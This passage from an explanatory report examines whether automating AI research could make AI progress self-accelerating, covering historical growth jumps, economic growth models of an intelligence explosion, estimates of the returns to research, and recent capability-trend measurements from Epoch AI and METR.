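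Jumps can also mark the start of a faster trend. After physicists discovered a new family of superconductors in 1986, the highest temperature at which any known material could superconduct rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.41. One material in that family, found in 1987, was 140 years ahead of the old trend.

AI Impacts also checked two cases from AI and found no jump of more than ten years in either. One was the rating of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The other was AlexNet, the neural network whose win in a 2012 image-recognition contest helped start the current era of AI. The AlexNet finding is weak evidence because there were only two earlier years of contest results to extrapolate from, but it suggests that a system can change the direction of a field without being far ahead of the existing trend.

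### A feedback loop that ran for a million years

Royal Navy ships grew along a curve that, if extended, would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. The Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve, compared with about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. Ship size did not keep following the curve, and it apparently took about forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the Great Eastern.

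World population followed a curve of the same shape for far longer. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explains it with two assumptions. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists, so a larger population produces faster technological change. But for most of history better technology did not make people richer for long. It fed more people, who then produced more inventions. The resulting equation is:

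growth rate of population = g × p / (1 − α)

Here p is the population and g is each person's research productivity. α is the elasticity of output with respect to labour, or the percentage by which output rises when the workforce grows by one per cent. The growth rate rises in proportion to the population, whereas in exponential growth it stays constant.

The data fit this fairly well. About a million years ago there were perhaps 125,000 people, and their number grew by roughly 0.0003 per cent a year. In 1960 there were three billion, and their number grew by 2 per cent a year. Across the whole period, annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. The prehistoric figures are rough estimates, but Kremer gets a similar result when he uses only the period after 200 BC, and when he uses other scholars' population estimates.

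He also found a natural experiment in the end of the ice age, when rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If population drives invention, the larger regions, which could support more people, should have advanced faster. By 1500, the four regions ranked in exactly the same order in technology as in land area, and in roughly the same order in population density. The probability of this technology ranking occurring by chance is 1 in 24. But larger regions also have more species of plants and animals to domesticate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of population.

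If Kremer's relationship had held after 1960, world population would have gone to infinity in the early 2020s. Instead, growth slowed to 1.8 per cent a year in the 1980s, even though the population had reached about 4.5 billion. Kremer argues that incomes had finally outpaced population, and richer people have fewer children. The loop weakened because better technology no longer led to more people, although a larger population could still produce more inventions.

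This history makes it harder to treat faster-than-exponential growth as abnormal in itself. A growth model can describe the past well and still fail before its finite-time singularity, because people or firms start to behave differently. The history is also an example of self-reinforcing growth that no one steered. People had centuries to adapt to each stage because new inventors take decades to grow up. Copying an AI system doesn't take decades, which is one reason economists now apply equations like Kremer's, and a more general version by Charles Jones, to AI research.

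### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

William Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017) examined whether the modern US economy showed signs of another such acceleration. Its threshold for a singularity was economic growth above 20 per cent a year, which is extreme but far short of infinite.

Very cheap computing does not guarantee accelerating economic growth. Nordhaus calculates that the energy needed for one computer operation fell about ten-trillion-fold between ENIAC, a 1940s computer, and a modern desktop. Yet US productivity growth peaked in the 1950s. The effect of cheaper computing depends on how easily businesses can use it to replace workers, energy and materials, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above one, businesses devote a growing share of their spending to computing as it gets cheaper, and because computing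 helps to make more computing, growth keeps accelerating. If it is below one, the scarce inputs hold back the whole economy however cheap computing becomes.

In a simulation, Nordhaus set the elasticity at 1.25, kept the number of workers constant and let capital become 10 per cent more productive each year. Growth changed little for decades, then rose beyond the chart's range after about 70 years. An economy heading for a singularity could therefore seem ordinary for a long time, so Nordhaus looked for earlier signs.

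| Test | What Nordhaus found in US data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Can capital easily replace labour? | The elasticity was close to one | Ambiguous |
| Is productivity growth rising? | It had fallen to about 1 per cent a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Is capital's share of income rising? | It had risen by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Weakly positive |
| Is capital growing ever faster relative to output? | It had been falling slowly relative to output | Negative |
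| Is information capital a rising share of all capital? | It was, but the share of computers had recently fallen | Weakly positive |
| Is poor measurement hiding a boom? | Industries outside information technology showed no broad acceleration | Negative |

For the two positive tests, Nordhaus extended the trends and found that a singularity would still be a century or more away. In *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of the paper, one commenter objected that he used a small amount of fairly short-term data and a model with strong assumptions about technological change. The data also end before language models existed. If AI began to replace workers in many jobs, the elasticity could change, and a linear extrapolation from old data would not capture that change.

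Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows the same six indicators, but cautions that all six could be consistent with a takeoff without proving that one is coming. Rising productivity growth, probably the most direct of the six, remains in dispute. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* puts US productivity growth at about 1.9 per cent in 2025, just under the long-run average. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, quoted by Fortune (2026), sees a large contribution from AI in the information and communication industries, where output rose while employment fell. But firms can also produce more per hour by shedding staff they had kept on through a downturn, as CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* points out. Any boost from AI has so far been too small to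 settle the dispute. Like Christiano's measure of takeoff, these figures would show a speed-up in the laboratories only after a delay, if at all.

### Invention and diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor think such delays will continue. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they call normal although both transformed society. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, building a product with it, and diffusion, in which people and organisations adopt the product and change how they work. In their view, AI affects society mainly through diffusion, so its effects can't arrive faster than institutions can adapt.

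Narayanan and Kapoor's historical example is the electrification of factories. Owners gained little at first by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned the factory floor and retrained their workers. Adoption has to be slower still where mistakes can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Such experience makes hospitals cautious, and it takes time to acquire. Narayanan and Kapoor think slow adoption also gives people time to find problems and keep control.

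AI may spread faster than electricity did, however. Factory owners had to buy motors and rewire buildings, while anyone with a phone can use a new model on the day a company releases it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that having access to a tool is different from reorganising work around it. Their argument is persuasive for hospitals, but less so for a programmer who works alone and can change her methods in an afternoon.

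Nordhaus argues that steam and electricity multiplied human work, whereas an AI singularity would replace human intelligence. Reducing an aeroplane's crew from two pilots to one doubles labour productivity, he writes, but going from one pilot to none makes it infinite. By the same reasoning, an AI that could redesign a factory and train its staff would remove some of the delays that slowed the adoption of electricity. But it couldn't shorten a clinical trial that has to follow patients for two years, and it wouldn't settle who is legally responsible when the factory's products fail.

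The feedback loop in AI research is the biggest problem for the diffusion argument because it doesn't depend on adoption in the wider economy. A company's researchers can use a new model before anyone outside has access. Slow diffusion might still delay the effects on hospitals and factories by decades but have little effect on how soon the next model arrives. If Narayanan's separate argument about real-world data is right, the loop itself could be slower, but that argument concerns research rather than adoption.

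Some effects of a technology don't depend on wide adoption. The United States tested the first nuclear weapon in July 1945 and used another against Hiroshima three weeks later, while only a small number of people controlled the technology.

### The marks of ordinary acceleration

The best-supported mark of ordinary acceleration is that progress depends on growing outside inputs. For AI, the clearest departure would be self-sustaining acceleration. The people who supply the inputs may be able to slow progress, but whether they would do so is a question of control rather than growth.

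The claim that ideas get harder to find is also about growth, and the evidence for it is weaker. It doesn't rule out acceleration. Kremer argues that population growth accelerated for most of history because the number of potential inventors kept rising, and his more general model allows later discoveries to be harder. If AI became a large new source of research effort, progress could speed up even as ideas kept getting harder to find.

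Slow adoption that leaves time to correct course is a mark of control. The historical record gives better evidence that adoption was slow than that people used the time to correct course. Companies began selling leaded petrol in the 1920s, when doctors were already warning about lead poisoning, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped only in 2021. People had almost a century to act and wasted most of it. With AI, there could also be much less time to correct course in the laboratories than in the rest of the economy.

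## Growth models: when acceleration sustains itself

Economists, computer scientists and philosophers have worked out conditions under which AI progress would keep speeding up without extra people or chips. Many of their models elaborate a single equation:

dA/dt = k × A^r

Here, A is some measure of how good AI is, dA/dt is the rate at which it improves, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent r sets how strongly today's AI affects that rate. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes 12 months.

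| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 | 24 | 34 | No limit |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | No limit |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | About 41 months |

Growth is exponential when r is exactly 1, slower than exponential below that and faster above it. If r is 1.5 and the first doubling takes 12 months, each later doubling takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before, and all the doubling times add up to 12 / (1 − 0.707), or about 41 months. In the equation, A doubles infinitely many times within that period, which is called a finite-time singularity. The twentieth doubling would take about 12 hours. Ord points out that even if the equation stopped fitting reality before the singularity, it could still describe a large part of the growth better than an exponential does.

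### From human researchers to AI researchers

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of innovation that several recent models of AI progress start from. It includes the number of researchers:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated effort. If it is 0.8, doubling the number of researchers raises their combined output by only 74 per cent. β is above zero and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers stays the same, the exponent on A is below 1, so each doubling of A takes longer than the last. Steady growth therefore needs a growing research effort, as Bloom and colleagues found for computer chips.

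The model changes if AI can do the research. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson suppose that AI does all AI software research while the stock of chips stays fixed. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The number of researchers, L, is then proportional to algorithmic efficiency, A, and the exponent on A rises from 1 − β to 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β.

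The ratio λ/β therefore determines whether progress accelerates. It measures the returns to research, roughly the number of times software doubles each time the total of all past research doubles. Eth and Davidson also call this ratio r, but it differs from the exponent in the first equation. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, for example, the returns are 2 and the exponent is 1.5.

Forethought illustrates the two outcomes with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is efficient enough to run two researchers on the same chips. If the next two doublings require 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If they require only 3 and 4.5 papers, the three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If that pattern continued, all later doublings would happen within eight months of the start. Ideas get harder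 to find in both cases, but in the second the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers each doubling requires.

Growth that eventually fizzles out could still be fast at first. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency now doubles about every six months, and that full automation might cut this to a month or two. If the first doubling then took a month and the returns were 0.7, the next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about 30-fold in under a year, even though each doubling took longer than the last. With returns of 3, the next four doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

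Two cases with the same returns can also move at very different speeds. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months in both. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, all the doublings fit within the 41 months in the table. If λ is 0.2 and β is 0.1, the returns are still 2, but the doublings take about 15 years. A low λ means that extra researchers working at the same time add little, a problem that Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* discusses. Copying an AI system a million times would then speed up research by much less than a factor of a million.

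Steady exponential growth requires returns of exactly 1, which would be an odd coincidence. Eth and Davidson suggest that people could still keep progress close to exponential by putting up barriers when it seemed too fast and removing them when it seemed too slow, much as governments tightened and relaxed restrictions during the COVID pandemic. Reactor operators do something similar with control rods. People would then be controlling the growth rate, but this would depend on their noticing the acceleration in time to respond.

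Eth and Davidson hold the stock of chips fixed to isolate the software loop, but companies would probably keep buying more. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that help one another, in an economy where higher output funds further research. Growth becomes explosive if all these loops together overcome diminishing returns, even if none of them could do so alone. In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. This result shows how much the loops can reinforce one another in a model, but it is weaker evidence about dates because the simulation assumes that software research is fully automated from the start.

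The hardware loops may be stronger than the software loop. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that a loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 65 per cent for chip technology, 80 per cent for chip production and 50 per cent for software. Past returns to hardware research were high, at about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, although Eth and Davidson think these figures may be somewhat too high.

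### Estimates of the returns to research

The same ratio applies when people do the research, so economists can estimate it from past data by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) did this for several kinds of software. The best data came from the chess program Stockfish and gave returns of 0.825, below the threshold. The central estimates for the other kinds of software were higher, but the ranges were wide.

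| Field | Central estimate of returns | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, use of training data | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

Only the range for logic solvers lies entirely above 1, and these programs have little in common with language models. GovAI cites a later analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which gives central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. GovAI concludes that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion, but acknowledges that the data are limited and the models stylised.

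The simplest way to estimate the returns to research is to divide the growth rate of the software by the growth rate of the research effort. Erdil and colleagues warn that this overestimates the returns, probably by a lot for chess. It is also unclear how to measure research effort, since a count of the researchers in a field doesn't reflect how good they are or what equipment they have.

Eth and Davidson raise the estimate for computer vision to a range of 1 to 4, because it leaves out entirely new capabilities and improvements made after a model's main training. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more computing power every year and AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips would not. Both adjustments are matters of judgement, and the final range includes values above and below the threshold.

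### A threshold of 15 per cent per point

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to calculate whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. They measure each step by its elasticity and multiply the results:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

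If the product is above 1, a one per cent improvement in algorithms leads to a further improvement of more than one per cent after one trip around the loop, and progress speeds up without new outside inputs. If it is below 1, each trip adds less than the one before.

They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate the effect of algorithms on capability. In Epoch AI's data, doubling the training compute adds about 4.5 points to a model's score, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same. This makes the elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency 6.5 in their units.

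They have almost no direct evidence for the remaining term, so they calculate the value it would need, which is 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent more research productivity for each ECI point. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15 per cent more productive. At that rate, the 4.5 points gained from doubling algorithmic efficiency would roughly double research effort, which is just enough to keep growth exponential.

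They then compare this threshold with what has happened since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time had not clearly found that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet, and in a later survey Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain. That is ln 4 / 16, or about 9 per cent per point, which makes the product about 0.56, well below the threshold of 1. Reaching the threshold over those 16 points would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

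From this, Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration, although the loop appears to be getting stronger. They call the calculation rough, and every number in it is open to question.

| Input | Value used | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Threefold a year | A 2024 estimate for the first stage of training only; estimates for the whole process range from 3.5-fold to tenfold |
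| Growth in research effort | Threefold a year | Rests on total staff and chip numbers; the split of spending between people, experiments and AI is unknown |
| Capability gained from better algorithms | 4.5 points per doubling | Assumes that better algorithms and more compute are interchangeable at every scale |
| Productivity gain in early 2025 | None | Estimates varied, and one experiment found that AI slowed programmers down |
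| Productivity gain in 2026 | Fourfold | Engineers estimated their own gain |
| Rise in capability | 16 points | Ends at Opus 4.8, but the survey appeared in a report on another model, Claude Mythos Preview |

The fourfold gain is the weakest of these. Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely an overestimate, and a METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would mean about 4 per cent per point. The figure also describes engineers' work, but research needs computing power as well as labour. By one estimate, researchers' pay accounts for about a third of the cost of training a model. If labour has the same weight in research as a whole, even a real fourfold gain would add only about 3 per cent per point. All these corrections support the conclusion that the loop is still too weak to sustain itself.

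Other corrections point the opposite way. The 9 per cent is an average over 16 points, and early models may have contributed almost nothing. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each added about 17 per cent, which is above the threshold. The threshold could also be too high. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, as the highest estimate suggests, and research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

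Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the missing term, AI's contribution to research, without relying on people's reports of their own productivity. A company that spends its money well spends more on inputs that contribute more, so the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems should reflect how much AI contributes. Older estimates imply that one ECI point is worth as much as running 15 to 30 per cent more copies of a model. With the other inputs unchanged, the loop could sustain itself only if companies spent at least half of their research budgets on running AI systems, and on the lower estimate even the entire budget would fall slightly short. The actual share is unknown outside the companies, but this method suggests that acceleration would not sustain itself if most of the research budget went on salaries and experiments.

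The evidence therefore suggests that the loop is still below the threshold, but the estimate of how far below depends mostly on one survey. The evidence is too weak to rule out that the newest models are close to the threshold.

### Where computing power, data and people could hold back the loop

The product of elasticities can fall as AI improves, because an input that AI cannot supply may start to limit progress. Computing power for experiments is the strongest candidate. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that OpenAI used about 10 per cent of its research compute in 2024 on final training runs and the rest on experiments and other training that never reached a product.

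Whether more AI labour can make up for a shortage of experiments depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute at AI companies, and got opposite results from two models. In their baseline model, labour and compute are strong substitutes, so companies could replace experiments with more labour. In the alternative model, where useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, the elasticity is close to zero, so extra labour achieves almost nothing without a proportional increase in compute.

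The two growth models differ on whether a better algorithm lets researchers run more experiments. Suppose the algorithm halves the compute needed to train an AI model of a given quality. If researchers can learn what they need from models of that quality, they can now run twice as many experiments on the same chips. But if an experiment is informative only when it uses, say, one per cent of the compute of the largest training run, a company with fixed hardware can run no more experiments than before, because each one still needs as many chips, even though it trains a better model.

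Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to find ways around the compute shortage. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute, so small experiments can sometimes stand in for large ones. AI systems might also catch bugs before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the answer is clear. These savings are plausible, but each can happen only once, so they would delay the bottleneck without removing it unless algorithms kept reducing the compute that informative experiments need. Whitfill and Wu's data on compute and wages are too limited to settle which model is right, and Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

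Training compute could be a separate bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster for large training runs (about 2.5-fold a year) than for small ones (1.5-fold). In the extreme case, new algorithms help only on bigger computers, so capability would eventually stop rising if hardware stayed fixed. But the pattern could also have arisen because companies kept buying more chips and looked for algorithms that suited their growing hardware. Researchers with fixed hardware might look for different ones.

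Data could limit progress too, especially if much of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Companies can filter poor text out of their data only once, but AI could help design an endless supply of new exercises for reinforcement learning. Those exercises are much less certain to be useful in areas where answers can't be checked.

Human labour remains a bottleneck as long as some research tasks need people. Suppose people must do a tenth of the work and AI can do the rest almost instantly. Even if everyone moves to that tenth, research can speed up at most tenfold, however many copies of the AI the company runs. Greater efficiency provides more copies, but greater capability raises the limit by shrinking the share of work that needs people. Cutting that share from a tenth to a hundredth raises the limit from tenfold to a hundredfold. *Efficiency vs Capability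 in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the two effects separately and leaves out the bottlenecks in training and experiments. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to the remaining tasks fast enough.

Money can relieve several of these shortages. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and this is already happening within individual companies. But this loop depends on investors, power companies and planning authorities, any of whom can interrupt it. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

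### Narrow acceleration and short spurts

Cunningham and colleagues' condition covers only narrow capabilities, the ones that help improve algorithms. For broad capabilities, they add a term for whether better algorithms are becoming more or less useful outside AI research. Suppose the total strength of the research loop is 1.2, so that algorithms improve ever faster, but this term is −0.3. The sum is 0.9, so growth in broad capabilities slows.

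A growth spurt can end even while AI is still improving its own part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only the second. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total compute needed to 55 per cent of the original, and making it a hundred times as efficient cuts it to 50.5 per cent. Overall efficiency never doubles, however good the AI becomes at its half. Someone measuring the loop early in such a spurt could find a product above 1, and a year later find one far below 1.

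Spurts like this seem likely, because it is easier to test whether code runs faster than whether a new neural network design will still work at a much larger scale. A spurt could still matter a great deal if it lasted long enough for AI to learn to do the harder part.

### Amplification that nobody notices

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar threshold by asking what happens to a small improvement as it passes through successive rounds of development. His measure works like the reproduction number of a disease, the average number of people whom each infected person infects:

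R = χa / σ

Here a is the extra research productivity that a small gain in AI capability could produce, χ is the share of it that survives the development process, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next round, while if R is below 1, the effects of each improvement die away. In Jones's model with AI researchers, R equals the returns to research, λ/β, if nothing is lost in development.

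The share χ accounts for whatever is lost between an AI's contribution and the next model. An AI may write code that fails review, or propose experiments that the company has no chips to run. If a is 3, σ is 2 and half of the benefit survives, R is 0.75. If the company improves its testing so that 80 per cent survives, R rises to 1.2 without any change in the AI. A loop can be strong even when people remain part of it, provided they check and use the AI's work efficiently. Full autonomy does not guarantee a strong loop, since the loop can be weak if most of the system's output is useless.

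The overall pace of research does not appear in the formula. A company that doubles its researchers and chips finds improvements twice as fast, but also uses up the easy ones twice as fast, and in Burtsev's basic model the effects cancel. Fast growth is therefore not sufficient for self-amplification, nor is it necessary, because when R has only just passed 1, improvements amplify so slowly that progress looks the same as before. Burtsev concludes that researchers cannot tell from a steep capability curve whether AI progress is self-amplifying, and need to measure the feedback and the rising difficulty of finding improvements directly.

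Burtsev's simulations show that a feedback loop can matter a great deal even when R stays below 1. In his example without feedback, human-level AI takes 24 years and superintelligence another 72. With weak feedback, R never reaches 1, but human-level AI arrives about three years earlier and superintelligence about 22 years earlier. In another version, R rises slightly above 1 and falls back well before human-level AI, and the gap between the two milestones shrinks to about 12 years. R falls back because Burtsev assumes that each approach to AI has a limit, and that progress gets harder without bound as it nears that limit. A new approach could raise the limit and start the process again. Burtsev chose the numbers in these examples to show the range of behaviour and does not offer them as forecasts.

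He also shows that several companies can form a self-amplifying loop together even if none of them has one alone. For example, if two companies each have an internal R of 0.7 and pass improvements to each other with a strength of 0.5, through published papers, shared tools and staff who change jobs, their combined R is 1.2. A calculation based on one company's staff, like the one for Anthropic, would leave out this effect.

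### Why the length of a round matters

An improvement speeds up research only after someone builds it into a new system, which takes time. In Burtsev's model, this delay limits how fast improvements can compound, however much the company spends. With R at 1.5 and a delay of six months, a small lead takes at least about ten months to double.

Ord shows that this delay, the loop's generation time, also determines whether a finite-time singularity is possible. In the equation dA/dt = k × A^r, every tiny improvement feeds back immediately, but real progress comes in rounds. If no round can be shorter than some fixed minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total by that date is finite.

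Growth can still be faster than any exponential. Suppose an AI has a capability of 2 on some scale and squares it every three months. Its capability reaches 65,536 after a year and a number with 78 digits after two. Its doubling time falls towards zero, but its capability is finite on every date. Models built on the first equation exclude this kind of growth, because in them all faster-than-exponential growth ends in a singularity. Ord finds that once a model includes rounds of fixed length, growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite becomes the normal case.

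For a true singularity, the rounds have to get shorter quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example based on Moore's law. If AIs doing research double the speed of chips in two years and then run on the faster chips, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings then fit into four years. The gains per round can be small as long as they add up without limit. But if the first round takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 4, and so on, with each round lasting 12 months divided by its number, the rounds shrink too slowly for a singularity.

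Eth and Davidson think training time need not prevent an explosion. If algorithms became 30 times as efficient, a company could cut a two-month training run to a third of its length and still use ten times as much effective compute. Repeating this would make each run shorter than the last. Ord doubts this could continue indefinitely. Some self-improvement loops are short, such as an AI rewriting its own instructions in seconds, but they improve only a small part of the system and would soon stop producing gains. He expects that the longer loops could get much shorter, but that each has some minimum length.

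He thinks an explosion could plausibly pass through several phases. Progress starts at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, rounds get shorter and growth speeds up. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, and eventually it levels off near some limit. Only the second phase is faster than exponential, but other phases could also be dangerous. If AI merely made progress ten times as fast, without any further acceleration, people would have to deal with a decade of change every year.

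### What a measurement today could establish

These models prove mathematically that progress accelerates if the returns to research are above 1, AI can replace human researchers, and computing power does not run short. Whether the returns are above 1 is an empirical question about research inside a few companies. GovAI finds a path to an explosion that is consistent with the existing evidence, but Whitfill and Wu use two models to show that the same evidence can also be consistent with a bottleneck that prevents one.

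Better data would help to decide between them. Cunningham and colleagues propose that a company randomly vary the labour and computing power it gives its research teams and compare their progress. But near the threshold, the models' predictions depend on differences much smaller than any current measure of AI capability can detect. Acceleration sustains itself if the product is 1.1 but not if it is 0.9, and each input to the estimate of 0.56 is uncertain by much more than that difference.

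Even an exact measurement would give only the present strength of the loop. Ord explains that whether growth ends in a singularity depends on the whole path ahead, including levels of capability that no system has reached, so no measurement over a limited range can confirm it or rule it out. For example, if monthly growth went from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent and kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, capability would stay finite on every date, even though the early figures might look like the start of a singularity. A product above 1 next year would mean that AI progress was sustaining its own acceleration at that point, but not whether this would continue for a month or a decade.

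## Capability trends: what faster progress does and does not show

The best AI models have improved faster since 2024 on both main measures. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that progress accelerated by 90 per cent on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from April 2024, and by 40 per cent on METR's time horizon from October 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before the change and about 15 points a year after it, but advises caution about scores from before 2023. Using data to August 2026, Epoch AI puts the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

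These figures show that progress sped up, but not that it is still speeding up. Recent years would look faster than earlier ones whether the pace rose once or kept rising. Only a pace that kept rising would suggest that AI progress sustains its own acceleration.

### One change of slope, or many

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a fixed date. It applied them to the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from a coding benchmark called WeirdML. The analysts fitted each curve to the early data, used it to predict the scores of models released over the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the test. This favours curves that predict well over curves that only fit past data.

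On three of the four measures, two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. But several curves that keep bending upwards did nearly as well on individual measures, so the result doesn't rule out continuing acceleration. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, although that series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

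The exact date of the change is also uncertain. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, five months after the break in the ECI. Ho and colleagues warn that their method looks for a single break, while real acceleration might be more continuous. April 2024 is therefore the date where a line with one bend best fits the data, and there may have been no specific change that month.

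### What METR's doubling times depend on

METR (2026) recalculated its time horizons in January 2026 with a larger set of tasks. The doubling time depends heavily on where the calculation starts, and also on which tasks it uses.

| Start of the trend | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (old estimates for models before 2023) | 3.6-fold |
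| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

A single change in the doubling time could produce the apparent runaway growth in the last column, because the three periods overlap. If the change had come at the start of 2024, the trend from 2019 would mix many slow years with a few fast ones, while the trend from 2023 would include fewer slow years.

Changing the tasks also changed the measured growth rate. Since 2024, the horizon has grown about tenfold a year on the old tasks and 17-fold on the new ones. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent, so growth between them looked faster. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

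In March 2026 METR corrected its calculations, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. At a doubling time of 89 days, a 20 per cent cut equals about a month of progress. The correction had little effect on the longer trend. Globaia, a website that charts AI data, gives a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, using data to April 2026, compared with 131 before.

The task set's ceiling is a more serious problem. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and the best model reached roughly 17 hours in April 2026. If progress sped up sharply after that, these tasks would hardly have shown it. The longer tasks that METR introduced in November were meant to help, but a new task set can change the slope of the measured trend again.

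Requiring a higher success rate can change how a model compares with older ones. On the old tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent, about the same as older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Across many models, however, METR finds very similar trends at the two success rates. It doesn't report a 99 per cent horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

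### Comparing successive doublings

Comparing how long successive doublings take shows whether growth is a faster exponential or keeps accelerating. Suppose two AI systems start with a time horizon of one hour. The first doubles its horizon every four months. The second takes five months for its first doubling, and each later doubling takes 80 per cent as long as the one before.

| | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Horizon after a year |
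|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster exponential | 4 months | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 hours |
| Continuing acceleration | 5 months | 4 | 3.2 | 2.6 | About 7 hours 40 minutes |

After a year the accelerating system is slightly behind, so its level doesn't show that it is the one accelerating. The doubling times do show this, but only if the measurements are accurate enough. Telling a four-month doubling time from one of 3.2 months requires measuring the horizon to within about 15 per cent. METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from about half the estimate to more than twice it.

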